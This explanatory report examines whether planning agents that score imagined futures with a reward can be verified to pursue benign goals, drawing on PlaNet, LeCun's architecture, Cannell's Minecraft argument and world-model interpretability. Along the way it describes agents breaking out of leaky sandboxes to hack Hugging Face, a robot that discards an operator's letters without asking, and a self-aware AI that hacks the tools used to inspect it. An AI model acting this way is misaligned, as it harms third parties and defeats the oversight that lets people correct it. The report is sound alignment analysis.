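# Can a planning agent that scores imagined futures with a reward be verified to pursue benign goals?

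## How a planning agent chooses by imagining futures

A planning agent is a computer program that decides what to do by predicting where different courses of action would lead and comparing the results. Its central part is a world model, which takes the present situation and a proposed action and predicts the situation that follows. Many other agents learn to go directly from camera image to movement, without making predictions. People plan in a similar way when they pause before setting a glass near the edge of a table, an example that *Agents that imagine and plan* (Pascanu, Weber and colleagues, 2017) uses to introduce the idea.

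This kind of planning agent uses one part to predict futures and a separate part to score them. Some researchers therefore hope that people can identify the agent's goals by inspecting those parts, or at least check the goals, before trusting the agent with anything important. Others think this hope is mistaken, and much of the disagreement is about how the parts work together.

### The planning loop

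Engineers call the general scheme model predictive control. Cai, Stolzenburg and Obst (2026), in *World-Model Gradient Refinement in CEM*, describe the version that uses a learned world model. The agent repeats these steps for as long as it runs:

1. It observes. A neural network called an encoder compresses the camera image or other sensor readings into a latent state, a list of numbers that stands for the situation and that a person may be unable to read as a picture or a description.
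2. It proposes. A search procedure, the planner, draws up many candidate action sequences, each several steps long.
3. It predicts. The world model computes the latent state that would follow the first action, takes that prediction as its new starting point, applies the second action, and so on. The resulting chain of states is one imagined future, also called a rollout.
4. It scores each imagined future with a single number.
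5. It acts, usually by carrying out only the first action, or the first few, of the best sequence.
6. It observes again, drops the rest of the plan and starts over.

The agent replans so often because it bases each prediction on the one before, so small errors add up. *AI World Models*, the slides for a talk, compares this replanning to a car's GPS recalculating the route as the car moves.

In its basic form the score is a discounted sum of predicted rewards:

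$$S = \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \gamma^{k}\, \hat{r}(z_k, a_k)$$

Here $S$ is the score of one plan, and the horizon $H$ is the number of steps in the plan. The counter $k$ runs from 0, the present step, to $H-1$, the last. The latent state at step $k$ is $z_k$. The encoder supplies $z_0$, and the world model predicts the others. The plan's action at step $k$ is $a_k$, and $\hat{r}(z_k, a_k)$ is the predicted reward for taking that action in that state. The discount $\gamma$ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With a discount of 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as the same reward now. Some papers use costs instead of rewards and look for the lowest total, which is equivalent because a cost is a reward with the sign reversed.

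Suppose a planner compares two plans of two steps each, using a discount factor of 0.9. The predicted reward at each step is 1 for Plan A and 2 for Plan B.

- Plan A: 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9
- Plan B: 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8

The agent picks B, carries out B's first action and plans again from wherever that leads. All four rewards in this comparison are predictions, so the agent picks B even if B would in fact earn nothing. The sum covers only two steps, so a plan that earns 2 and 2 and then breaks the robot also scores 3.8.

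### PlaNet and the cross-entropy method

Machine planning had its early successes in games. Pascanu and colleagues pointed out that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, could search ahead because the rules of Go let a program predict almost perfectly what a move will do. A robot has no such rules for predicting what its actions will do. In *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) introduced the Deep Planning Network, or PlaNet, an agent that had to learn to make these predictions from camera images. They ran it on six simulated control tasks, including making a two-legged figure walk and catching a ball in a cup.

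PlaNet learns a transition model, which is its world model, and a reward model, which predicts the reward for a latent state. Both learn from recorded attempts at the task. The first five attempts consist of random actions. After that, PlaNet plans with its partly trained models and adds the resulting attempts to the training data. It has no policy network (a network that outputs actions directly), so it chooses actions by search. Training also produces a decoder that can turn latent states back into images. The planner does not use these images to choose actions, so a person who wants to see an imagined future has to run the decoder separately.

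PlaNet searches for a plan with the cross-entropy method. For each action in the plan, it keeps a bell curve over possible values, at first wide and centred on zero. It draws 1,000 action sequences from these curves, each 12 steps long, and scores them with the two models. It then refits the curves to the 100 best sequences, so that the next 1,000 draws fall mostly near those that scored well. After ten rounds, PlaNet carries out the action at the centre of the first step's curve. It therefore imagines 10,000 action sequences for every action it chooses. *Introducing PlaNet* (Hafner, 2019) gives the same figure. PlaNet's score is the sum of predicted rewards, which is the formula above with $\gamma$ set to 1.

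Two features of this search matter to anyone inspecting it. First, the action that PlaNet carries out is an average over 100 good plans, so it need not belong to any single imagined future that the planner scored. (The version in Cai and colleagues returns the best single sequence instead.) Second, the world model ranks the plans and, through the refitting, also determines where the planner searches next. To test the effect of this second role, Cai and colleagues replaced the model's choice of best plans in one early round with the plans that performed best in the simulator, then continued the search with the same model. The final plan performed better in all 12 of their test cases, so early ranking errors by the model can evidently affect the rest of the search.

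After 500 attempts, PlaNet came close, on every task but one, to the score of a strong agent that had no world model and had trained on 100,000 attempts. Hafner and colleagues also ran the same search with the true simulator in place of the learned models, which gives a rough idea of how much prediction errors lower the score. On a task of spinning an object with a finger, the search scored 825 with the simulator and 700 with the learned models. On a running task, it scored 656 with the simulator and 662 with the learned models. These scores are averages over whole attempts, so they don't measure how often a single imagined future is badly wrong.

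### Planners in current use

Many of the newer world models learn without any reward. LeWorldModel, by Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, learns only from recorded images and actions. To give it a task, the user supplies a picture of the desired result. The encoder turns that picture into a latent state $z_g$, and the planner looks for the actions whose final predicted state $\hat{z}_H$ lies closest to it, with the cost

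$$C = \lVert \hat{z}_H - z_g \rVert^2$$

which is the squared distance between the two lists of numbers. In the terms used so far, the reward is zero until the last step and then equals minus this distance. The loop is otherwise the same.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, list DINO-WM, PLDM, V-JEPA 2-AC and JEPA-WM as models that plan in much the same way. The usual planner is still the cross-entropy method. In the released settings that Tian and colleagues used, it draws 300 action sequences in each of 30 rounds and refits to the best 30. The main alternative is model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which in its basic form averages all the sampled sequences, giving better ones more weight. Some variants of the cross-entropy method, such as the iCEM planner used in *Progress-JEPA* (2026), save computation by reusing good plans from one round in the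 next.

Other planners use the slope of the predicted score to adjust the actions in the direction that improves it. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) describes one such planner, GRASP, which starts from a noisy straight line between the present state and the goal. H-JEPA plans this way at several time scales, with an upper level picking subgoals and the lowest level picking movements. In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) keep H-JEPA's world model but train a separate network to propose plans. In the simplest version, the world model is used only to choose among the proposals.

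Some of this work now uses real robots. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), researchers further trained a model that had learned from internet video on 62 hours of robot recordings. They then had it plan grasping and moving tasks in places it had not seen, using subgoals they supplied. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) summarises the architecture that Yann LeCun proposed in 2022, which also uses this loop, with a cost module as the scorer.

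An agent can also use a world model to practise during training and then act from a fixed policy. Maes and colleagues note that such an agent no longer needs its world model once training ends. It imagines no futures when it acts, so there are none to inspect. This report's question about verification therefore concerns agents that plan while they act.

### Where the score comes from

The stated reward is the rule that designers wrote or trained and that they say the agent maximises. A hand-written reward is a coded formula, such as one point for every second that a robot stays upright. A learned reward is a network trained on examples of good and bad outcomes to predict the score of new ones, as PlaNet's reward model does. A value function is a learned estimate of the total reward that will follow a given state. A planner can add this estimate, suitably discounted, at the point where the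 imagined future stops.

A reward that scores futures by their distance to a goal picture is partly hand-written and partly learned. People wrote the formula for the distance, but training produced the space in which the planner measures it.

### What verification would have to establish

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) defines the alignment problem as ensuring that AI systems pursue goals that match human values or interests. Here, "benign" describes a pursued objective that matches those values or interests. The pursued objective is whatever the agent's choices aim at or bring about. It may differ from the stated reward, so an agent with a harmless reward formula in its code can still pursue something harmful.

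Verifying that the objective is benign means establishing this in advance, with strong enough grounds to rely on the agent in situations where nobody has yet observed it. The strictest form of verification would be a mathematical proof. Ngo and colleagues hold that this is out of reach for present neural networks, which are in effect black boxes, and that people must rely on informal analysis. In practice, verification means some mixture of inspection and testing, and the dispute is over how much these can show.

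A planning agent's imagined futures must be accurate, it must choose among them by the stated reward, and the highest-scoring future must be acceptable to people. If all three conditions hold, the agent's choice leads to the result it predicted, and people can accept that result. Any one condition can fail while the other two hold. Take a household robot that has to bring a glass of water to someone at the dinner table.

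Suppose first that the reward is sensible: it gives points when the glass stands within reach of the person who asked, and takes away many more if anything breaks or spills. The robot picks the plan with the highest score, but its world model wrongly predicts that the glass will stay up with half its base over the table's edge, and the glass falls. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulated case of this kind, in which a robot had to open a door. The world model predicted that the chosen action would open it, but the door stopped halfway.

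The robot can still fail when its predictions are correct and its reward is the same. Suppose that during training almost every glass went to the seat by the window, and the robot learned a shortcut that sends its arm there. It still imagines futures, and the highest-scoring one has the glass in front of the person who asked, at the other end of the table, but the arm goes to the window seat anyway. An inspector who examined the predictions and the reward would have found nothing wrong with either.

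In a milder version of this failure, which Jia and colleagues call a search failure, the score does drive the choice but the planner never tries the best plan. They examined 20 failed plans for pushing a block into position, a task for which they already knew a solution. In 17 of them, the known solution scored higher by the planner's own measure than every candidate they had recorded. For verification, this is less worrying than the shortcut, since the agent is at least trying to raise the stated reward. But knowing which plan scores highest is still not enough to predict what the agent will do.

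Finally, suppose the predictions are right and the robot follows its reward faithfully, but the reward depends only on how soon the glass is on the table. The table is full, so the quickest plan is to push someone's dinner onto the floor, and the robot does it. Its world model correctly predicts that the plate will fall, but the reward gives the plate no weight. A score can also miss simpler things, such as whether a cup has tipped over. *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (2026) examined world models that plan by distance to a goal and found that their latent states mixed tipped cups with upright ones. In a task with cups, planning towards goals forty steps away failed in 38 to 52% of trials, depending on how the model had been trained.

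Progress on one of these conditions can make matters worse if another has failed. Ngo and colleagues give the example of an agent like PlaNet whose reward model is systematically biased. A better world model would make this agent more competent at pursuing the wrong goal. In the dining room, a robot with a poor world model might never have predicted that pushing the plate aside saves time.

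## The view that a hand-written objective settles what the agent wants

With most trained AI systems, nobody writes the goal down. Engineers reward or correct a network's outputs, which changes its internal numbers, and people then have to infer its goal from its behaviour. A planning agent with a hand-written reward appears to avoid this problem. People wrote the rule that ranks its imagined futures and keep it in a separate part of the program that training never changes. On this view, anyone can learn the agent's goal by reading the code.

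The argument is that only the reward makes one outcome count as better than another. The world model predicts whether a glass will break or stay whole but does not rank either result above the other. The planner searches for plans with higher scores, whatever the scores measure. The reward's designers know what they put in it, and they can change the goal by editing the rule without changing the rest of the agent.

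Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, is the best-known advocate of building agents this way. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI safety, defended a more explicit version of the argument in an online exchange about an agent that makes diamond tools in a video game.

### LeCun's 2022 architecture

LeCun (2022) set out his design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, which he called a position paper expressing his vision rather than a technical paper. His colloquium slides (2022) and the course slides from Rose-Hulman (2024), an American engineering college, list six modules. The world model, the perception module (the encoder) and the actor (the planner) are familiar from the planning loop. LeCun adds these:

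- The cost module reduces a state to a single number, called energy. The number measures the agent's "discomfort", so lower is better.
- The short-term memory stores states together with their costs.
- The configurator adjusts the other modules for the task at hand.

The cost module has two parts, the intrinsic cost and the critic. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes the intrinsic cost as "hard-wired and immutable (not trainable)". It measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to the agent or a breach of behavioural limits that the designers coded in. The critic learns to predict future intrinsic cost, so it is a value function that counts costs instead of rewards. In Meta AI's account, the agent's ultimate goal is to keep the intrinsic cost low over the long run.

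If we leave out any costs for the particular task, a plan's total could take this form:

$$E = \sum_{k=1}^{H} I(z_k) + V(z_H)$$

Here $I$ is the intrinsic cost of a predicted state, and $V$ is the critic's estimate of the intrinsic cost that will build up after the plan ends.

Suppose a household robot plans ten steps ahead and its intrinsic cost $I$ includes a penalty for a flat battery. If the battery will run out at step 50, $I$ includes no battery penalty within the plan, so only the critic $V$ can count against the plan. With a badly trained critic, the robot would carry on until the flat battery came within its ten steps, and by then it might be too far from its charger. So even in LeCun's design, the score used to rank plans is partly learned. A defender can answer that the critic only learns to predict a quantity that people defined, and that they can compare its predictions with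 the costs the agent later records.

The configurator complicates the argument. Meta AI mentions task-specific costs alongside lasting ones, such as not wasting energy. The configurator has to turn "bring the water" into settings for the other modules, and it would presumably have to learn how. A learned component could then determine what the agent was working on while the designers' rule stayed unchanged. People who read the code would know the agent's permanent limits and drives, but they might not know everything it was trying to achieve at a given moment.

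### How guardrails limit a plan

LeCun begins his case that these agents are controllable by contrasting them with large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which produce text by predicting the next word. In a talk in Paris while he was at Meta, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called for systems that are controllable and safe by design. He said language models rely instead on fine-tuning, which is extra training that steers their answers.

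In an interview that the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網 paraphrased in June 2026 (*圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM*), he argued that fine-tuning and similar methods only make dangerous outputs less likely, and that an input unlike the training examples can still trigger one. An objective-driven agent would use its world model to simulate the results of many action sequences, discard any that break a safety constraint, and choose the remaining one that comes closest to its goal. According to the same report, the constraints are part of the objective, and the system is built so that it cannot violate them.

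Throwing out plans and adding constraints to the objective can lead to different choices. An agent that throws out plans solves this problem:

$$\min \sum_{k=1}^{H} T(z_k) \quad \text{subject to } g_i(z_k) \le 0 \text{ for every } i \text{ and } k$$

$T$ is the cost for the task, and each $g_i$ is a guardrail, a rule whose value rises above zero when a state crosses a limit. The agent applies every guardrail to every predicted state. An agent that has its guardrails inside the objective could instead add a penalty $G$ with some weight $\lambda$ (lambda):

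$$\min \sum_{k=1}^{H} \left[ T(z_k) + \lambda\, G(z_k) \right]$$

The robot at the crowded dinner table can get the glass down in 3 seconds by pushing the plate onto the floor, or in 10 seconds by going round the table. It loses one point for each second the task takes.

- With a penalty of 5 points for food on the floor, pushing costs 3 + 5 = 8 and going round costs 10, so the robot pushes the plate.
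- With a penalty of 50 points, pushing costs 53, so the robot goes round. It would still push the plate if going round took a full minute.
- If the robot throws out every plan that puts food on the floor, it goes round however long that takes.

If the robot throws out every plan that crosses a limit, it may have none left to choose from, so its designers also have to supply a safe default, such as standing still.

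LeCun's claim that the agent cannot violate its constraints fits a planner that rejects every plan it predicts will violate them. A penalty only lowers such a plan's score, so the agent could still choose it. But even the stricter planner checks only imagined futures, so a plan that violates a constraint will pass if the world model fails to predict the violation, such as a plate falling. Experiments are needed to measure how often learned models make such mistakes.

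In the June interview, LeCun accepted that people might design the cost function badly and the world model might predict wrongly. He called such failures debuggable and verifiable, unlike the errors of a language model. For example, after the plate has fallen, an engineer can apply the guardrail to the state that actually occurred. If that state violates the guardrail, the rule was sound and the prediction was wrong. If it doesn't, the rule has a gap. This is an advantage over a single large network in which no part has a defined function.

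Finding a fault after an accident is too late to justify relying on the agent beforehand. For that, its owners would need reason to believe that both the predictions and the rules will hold in untried situations. Byrnes argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that the design could lead to controllable AI only if someone first solves a hard problem centred on the intrinsic cost module.

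### AMI Labs and LeCun's statements in 2026

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs) in Paris. According to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026), the company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, and LeCun is its executive chairman.

AMI Labs says on its website that it wants to build systems that are "controllable and safe". It says that world models that take actions into account let a system "plan action sequences to accomplish a task, subject to safety guardrails". It wants to use them where safety and reliability matter most, including industrial process control, robotics and health care. AMI Labs does not explain there who would write the guardrails or how an agent would enforce them, and it reports no tests of them.

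In the June interview, LeCun also described how such a system might combine a language model to handle conversation and general knowledge, a world model to predict what actions do, and a separate decision layer to hold the cost function and safety constraints. This keeps the constraints out of the language model. But a request such as "tidy the kitchen" would presumably still pass through the language model before reaching the cost function, so the agent's task would depend on how a learned component interprets ordinary speech.

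In an interview that Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, published by Fortune on 1 October, LeCun said he was not worried about AI wiping out humanity and had "zero concerns" about a recent series of incidents with rogue AI agents. In one of these, in July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun said the agents had done exactly what people asked of them. He blamed the sandboxes, the closed environments that should have contained the agents, which he called leaky and badly designed.

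OpenAI builds its agents on language models, so the incident does not test LeCun's own design. But his explanation is relevant to the argument for hand-written goals. If the agents did what people asked and still broke into another company's systems, knowing the request was not enough to foresee the harm. Someone writing an objective by hand could leave the same gap by forgetting to include a limit.

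In Seoul on 12 October, LeCun argued that a system that acts in the world must be able to predict the consequences of its actions, and asked how anyone could otherwise make sure that it acts safely (*AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, The Korea Times, 2026). In his June interview, he gave the example of asking whether to walk to a car wash 100 metres away. Many language models recommend walking because it is close, although the car has to get there too. A planner with a good world model would predict that the person arrives without the car, but to reject that plan, it would also need a score that counts the car's absence as a failure.

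The Chinese financial site 金融界 reports in *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026) that LeCun, discussing safety in Seoul, acknowledged that users can trick language models into ignoring their restrictions and that fine-tuning alone cannot easily constrain them fully. He expected future objective-driven systems to check safety constraints before acting, and said that building this would not be simple but that engineering could solve it. The report also stresses limits on software permissions, which would restrain an agent from outside, whatever its objective. It adds that world models are still in development and have yet to be shown to predict and plan reliably in complex real settings.

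The Korean reporter 박 (2026) writes in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* that LeCun also called developing AI safer than building jets, given suitable safety standards. He expected AI to improve gradually in many fields, so that no system would suddenly appear with the power to rule people. Gradual progress would give engineers time to find and correct bad guardrails, but it would not show whether a particular guardrail was already right.

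### Cannell's diamond-tool agent

Cannell's exchange took place in the comments under his essay *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*. Another commenter had written that they did not know how to make an agent with a clear utility function module. They had drawn this lesson partly from the diamond maximizer problem, a thought experiment about specifying an agent that would make as much diamond as possible. A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for better outcomes, so it plays the same role as a reward.

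Cannell answered with an agent for Minecraft, a video game in which players dig up materials and make them into tools. It has three parts:

- A world model learns how the game works. Cannell assumes that it learns perfectly, so that its predictions match what the game's own program would do.
- A planning engine searches for the plans that lead to the most diamond tools. It can learn estimates of which actions and situations are promising, to save computing power, but it does not have to.
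- A utility function scores the results. A person codes it by hand, and it learns nothing.

He concluded that the learning parts of such an agent could not cause any problems.

This case is persuasive within the game. Minecraft's state includes a record of which items a player holds, so a few lines of code can count the diamond pickaxes. If the predictions are perfect and the planner has unlimited computing power, the agent will choose a plan that produces the most diamond tools. Nothing in the design would make it collect gold unless gold helped it get diamond tools.

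### The objections and Cannell's replies

The commenter objected that Cannell had changed the problem. They had meant an agent competent enough to transform the world, which would have to direct its own learning about new domains. Its concept of predicted diamond would then be hard to apply to its new abilities. For example, an agent that learned to grow crystals in a laboratory would need a way to tell which ones counted as diamonds. Cannell replied that no agent could be more competent in its own world than one with a perfect model of that world. For a new domain, designers would have to repeat all the steps, and the agent would have to relearn its concept of predicted diamond.

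In Minecraft, the rule for counting diamond tools is entirely hand-written. But that reply implies that if an agent has to relearn what counts as a diamond, its goal depends on what it learned, even when the instruction to maximise diamonds stays the same.

The commenter then tried to restate Cannell's position. Suppose a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, understands the world well enough to judge how far any piece of code would achieve some goal. People could then search for the code it rates highest. Cannell found this framing strange, since his agent just searches for plans and does not need to understand code or language. He agreed that the approach should work if people could pose the question properly and had reason to trust the answers. The commenter pointed out that people would still not know how the chosen code represented diamonds or aimed at them. Cannell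 replied that they would be trusting the superintelligence instead of the code, and the commenter accepted this. So the two agreed that an agent could have the right goal even if people could not confirm it by examining the agent.

Next, the commenter objected that a training signal is not a utility function. Changing the signal will somehow affect the trained system's goals, but it does not write an objective into the system. They saw the same problem in Cannell's proposal, which they compared with MuZero, a DeepMind program that plans with a learned model. They argued that the nearest thing to a utility function in the proposal was one AI's concept of predicted diamond, which someone would then train another AI to pursue. They had no confidence that the new AI would really maximise diamonds, and no clear idea how its goals would direct its behaviour.

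Cannell answered that there was only one AI. The hand-coded function scores the plans directly, so nobody trains a second system to pursue the score. This is a good answer for the agent he described, because the objection applies to agents that learn how to act from rewards. But the objection also applies if designers add the learned estimates that Cannell allows for efficiency, because training determines how those estimates represent the goal. The critic, a standard part of LeCun's design, produces estimates of this kind.

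The commenter's remaining objection was that nobody gets a perfect simulation in practice. An AI might contain a component that predicts diamonds well in a restricted domain, but if people then train an AI strongly to maximise that component's output, the differences between the restricted domain and the real world will add up. For instance, a detector trained on photographs of mines might score cut glass highly, and an agent searching hard for high scores could end up making glass. The commenter added that a predictor good enough to foresee what very intelligent systems will do is probably dangerous itself.

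Cannell replied that imperfect simulations work well enough for people and for many deep-learning agents. He argued that anyone who thinks imperfection is fatal has to explain how people steer the future with imperfect models of the world. He had also claimed that an agent that works in a simulation will work in reality if the simulation is accurate enough, and that simulators for self-driving cars are already good enough. LeCun was less confident about present systems when he spoke in Seoul. The Korea Times quotes him citing the lack of fully self-driving cars as a sign of how far machines still have to go in understanding the real world.

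### Three sources of error outside the simulation

Cannell accepted that his argument about harmless learning parts held only inside a simulation. For the real world, he listed three possible sources of error:

1. The learned world model may be imperfect.
2. The planning may be imperfect, because computing power is limited.
3. The utility function may be imperfect.

His main claim was that errors in the world model and planning are inevitable but do not necessarily push the agent towards strongly optimising the wrong utility function. He added that they cannot really do so.

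Simple cases support him. If the model wrongly predicts diamonds behind a wall, the agent digs there and finds stone. If the planner runs out of computing time, the agent may settle for a plan that makes two diamond tools when a better plan would make five. In both cases the agent makes fewer diamond tools but is still trying to make them. The block-pushing failures that Jia and colleagues examined mostly fit this pattern. A mistake in the utility function is different, because better predictions then only help the agent pursue the wrong goal, as with the biased reward model that Ngo and colleagues described.

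The claim is weaker when the model repeats the same mistake. Suppose it wrongly predicts that painting a stone pickaxe blue turns it into diamond. The agent may spend all its time painting pickaxes, even though its utility function correctly counts only diamond tools. In one sense the agent has the right goal, because it chooses plans for the diamond tools it expects, but in another sense it doesn't, because it reliably produces painted stone. Observing the results could correct the model, if the agent can tell painted stone from diamond. Cannell's claim holds up much better for what the agent aims at than for what it brings about.

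Cannell includes an imperfect utility function in his list, but his claim gives no assurance about it. People write this function, and the whole argument for known goals depends on it. Minecraft keeps a record that a utility function can read, but there is no such record of how much diamond is in the world, or of whether someone at the dinner table would mind losing their meal.

To verify an agent in advance, people would need to show something close to the claim that errors cannot produce a wrong goal. Cannell's comparison with people supports only the weaker claim that errors do not necessarily produce one. People often get what they want despite poor predictions, but nobody wrote their utility functions, so there is no written rule to check their choices against.

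The commenter asserted that the differences between a simulation and reality would add up, but gave no example and no estimate of how quickly. They also didn't show that the errors would tend to make the agent pursue a particular wrong goal rather than simply fail. Neither side proposed a way to measure whether a given agent's errors are small enough for the hand-written rule to predict its behaviour.

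## The view that goals can be checked by reading the agent's world model and plans

Cannell's critic worried that people would not know how a learned system represented diamonds. Other researchers think people can find out by reading the world model. If engineers could see what an agent knows and what it expects to happen, they could check its plans from outside, or find the concepts a good goal needs and build the goal from them.

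Supporters of this view disagree about where the readable model should come from. Some hope to decode the model inside the agent, and some would reconstruct it from the agent's choices. Others want engineers to write a separate model and prove that the agent is safe according to that model.

### Why a world model might be readable

The online essay *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* begins with a thought experiment about an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that could do the full range of human intellectual work. Engineers have tools that read and edit only its world model, so its plans, habits and values stay hidden. The essay argues that these tools would be enough to align the AGI, and that building them is a more realistic aim than learning to read the whole system. In the essay, a world model includes concepts, such as "tree", as well as the machinery that predicts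 what happens next.

The author expects an advanced AI to keep its world model in one place, separate from its other parts. An AI that played chess and argued with people could keep two unconnected models if the activities never overlapped. But if its opponent can argue with it during a match, a heated argument may distract them from the board, and their moves may show how they think, so the AI does better if it combines what it knows about both activities. Planning is another reason to keep a single model, because nobody can tell in advance which facts a plan will need.

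The author also expects the world model to store its concepts in a consistent format, because the planner and all the agent's learned habits can look things up in it only if the format is stable. Engineers who worked out this format could read the whole model at once instead of decoding it concept by concept. The author sees no similar reason for habits and goals to be consistent internally, so each might be disorganized in its own way.

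A consistent format would be of little use if the AI's concepts were unlike human ones. The author relies on the natural abstraction hypothesis, which says that efficient ways of summarising the world depend mostly on the world rather than on the observer. If that is right, an AI that has to predict how forests grow will form a concept close to the human concept of a tree.

The author admits that the evidence from existing systems is mixed. ROME is a technique for editing individual facts in a language model. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model writes about the tower as if it stood in Rome, but does not mention the tower when writing about Rome. An edit to a fact about cheese does not carry over to particular kinds of cheese. If the system had a single pooled model, both edits should have carried over to these related topics. The author suspects that researchers have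 not yet found the pooled model in these systems, or that one forms only in more capable AI. Either could be true, but both make the claim hard to test on existing systems.

Engineers build the world model in a planning agent like PlaNet as a separate part, so the doubt about whether it is separate does not apply. It is still unclear whether people could recognise the model's concepts. The author is also less confident about reading simulations than about reading stored concepts. When an agent imagines a particular scenario, its habits may interfere in ways that are hard to follow, although engineers should at least be able to see which concepts the scenario activates and how strongly. Checking a plan before the agent acts requires reading the simulation, which the argument supports less well.

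### Whether shared concepts reveal a goal

The author wants a readable world model mainly because people care about abstract things, while designers find it easiest to reward what sensors measure. For example, a robot rewarded for a kitchen floor that looks clean on camera might push the mess under a cupboard. With a readable world model, the designer could find the robot's concept of a clean kitchen and reward that instead.

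The essay suggests several ways to use such a concept:

- Engineers could train the existing AI further, so that its goal refers to the concept instead of a rough stand-in.
- They could keep the world model, throw away the rest of the AI and train a new policy (a rule for choosing actions) to pursue the concept.
- They could keep the world model and write a search procedure by hand to plan with it.

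A hand-written search over an extracted model would be a planning agent much like Cannell's, except that its utility function could refer to anything the model had a concept for, rather than only to what the game records.

The author considers human values as the goal but suspects that they may be too confused to form a single concept. More promising candidates include carrying out instructions as the person giving them meant them, and corrigibility, which roughly means accepting correction from people.

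A commenter objected that an agent's concepts do not determine its actions, since two agents with the same concepts but different purposes would behave very differently. A locksmith and a burglar, for example, may understand locks equally well. The author replied that the essay does not claim otherwise, and that knowing what a paperclip is does not make an agent want to make paperclips. The essay's plan is to take a world model that already contains the right concepts and build a different agent that cares about them.

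In this reply, the author defends the essay's plan for building a new agent, but concedes that a perfectly readable world model would not reveal the goal of an agent that is already running. The author mentions one possible exception, a highly reflective AI whose model of itself might describe its values, but advises against relying on this because an AI with such accurate self-knowledge might also be able to hack the tools people use to read it.

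The new agent needs checking too. If engineers train its policy, they again have to infer its goal from behaviour. If they write the search by hand, they avoid that problem but still have to choose the right concept. Another commenter warned that, depending on its training, a world model might hold several concepts that roughly match one human concept and have no match for others. The author agreed that an AI would learn only the abstractions it had a use for, but expected targets such as corrigibility to be concrete enough to find.

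### Locating an operator's values in the model

*Finding Goals in the World Model*, which came out of a 2022 training programme for alignment researchers, describes how an AI might get from a learned model to a utility function. Its three authors assume that the first AGI will resemble EfficientZero, a successor to MuZero, but with a much larger world model and a better search. To keep things simple, they aim it at the preferences of one person, the operator. The proposal works like this:

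1. Engineers train a world model and judge it only by how well it predicts observations.
2. During training, an "operator recognition" program picks out the part of the model that represents the operator. An "Agentometer" helps estimate the policy that the operator follows.
3. A "Utiliscope" turns this estimate into a probability for each utility function the operator might have. Each utility function scores sequences of the model's latent states.
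4. Once the estimate is good enough, engineers attach a hand-written search, which looks for actions whose predicted results score well. Learned shortcuts speed it up.
5. The agent keeps training. As its world model improves, so should its picture of what the operator wants.

Inverse reinforcement learning is a familiar technique for inferring goals from behaviour. This proposal applies it to the world model's representation of the operator. The model can use what it has learned about other people, psychology and moral philosophy to predict what the operator would do in situations that never came up.

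The Utiliscope prefers utility functions that are simple and that make the operator look competent. Let $q(U)$ be the probability that a randomly chosen policy would do at least as well as the operator's, judged by the utility function $U$. A small $q$ means that the operator is good at pursuing $U$. Let $K(U)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $U$. Then

$$P(U) \propto \frac{2^{-K(U)}}{q(U)}$$

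so each extra bit of complexity halves the probability of $U$, and each halving of $q$ doubles it.

Suppose the operator makes tea most afternoons but sometimes forgets. "Wants tea every afternoon" takes 20 bits to write, and one random policy in 1,024 satisfies it as well as the operator does. "Wants tea except on the days when there was none" takes 28 bits, and one policy in 2,048 does as well. The second description fits the behaviour better, which doubles its probability, but its 8 extra bits divide it by 256. The simpler description is 128 times as likely, so the Utiliscope treats the missed afternoons as lapses. Its proposers expect it to treat most human irrationality this way. If they are wrong, the procedure could produce a simple utility function whose best outcome the operator would hate.

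The authors have run the calculation only on a toy example with a few possible utility functions, policies and environments. To apply it to a real agent, they would have to find the computation that represents the operator inside a neural network and swap in other policies to see how they would have done. They write that it is unclear, even in principle, how to identify all the computations in such a network. The Agentometer might also detect agents that are simpler and more capable than the operator, such as chess programs, and copy their goals.

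A commenter raised a different problem, which would arise even if the estimate were sound. Suppose a household robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the operator wants some old letters thrown out. Throwing them out is worth 100 points if the operator wants that and −100 if not, while keeping them is worth 0. Throwing them out immediately is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20 points on average. Asking first is worth 0.6 × 100 = 60, because the robot then throws the letters out only if the operator wants that. But a robot that scores every outcome using its current 60/40 guess values throwing them out at 20, whatever the operator answers. It therefore values asking at only 0.6 × 20 = 12 points, and throws the letters out without asking. The commenter suspected that the proposed design would behave like this because it keeps the utility function separate from the world model.

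The authors became less confident as they worked. One of them first thought that the learned parts developing goals of their own was a side issue, but came to see it as the main problem with the approach. Another decided that designs like EfficientZero were unlikely to lead to AGI, and that the core of intelligence would be a powerful search that the system learned for itself. If so, engineers could no longer rely on a hand-written search that follows the utility function they supply.

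### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

These approaches require access to the agent's internals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) showed in *General agents contain world models* that, under certain conditions, people can recover a world model from an agent's choices alone. Their result covers agents with no separate world model, as long as they are competent at a wide enough range of goals.

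The agent lives in an environment with a finite number of states. It can see the whole state and get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of each action's outcomes are fixed. People give it a goal made up of a sequence of sub-goals, and the number of sub-goals is the goal's depth, $n$. A goal can also include alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

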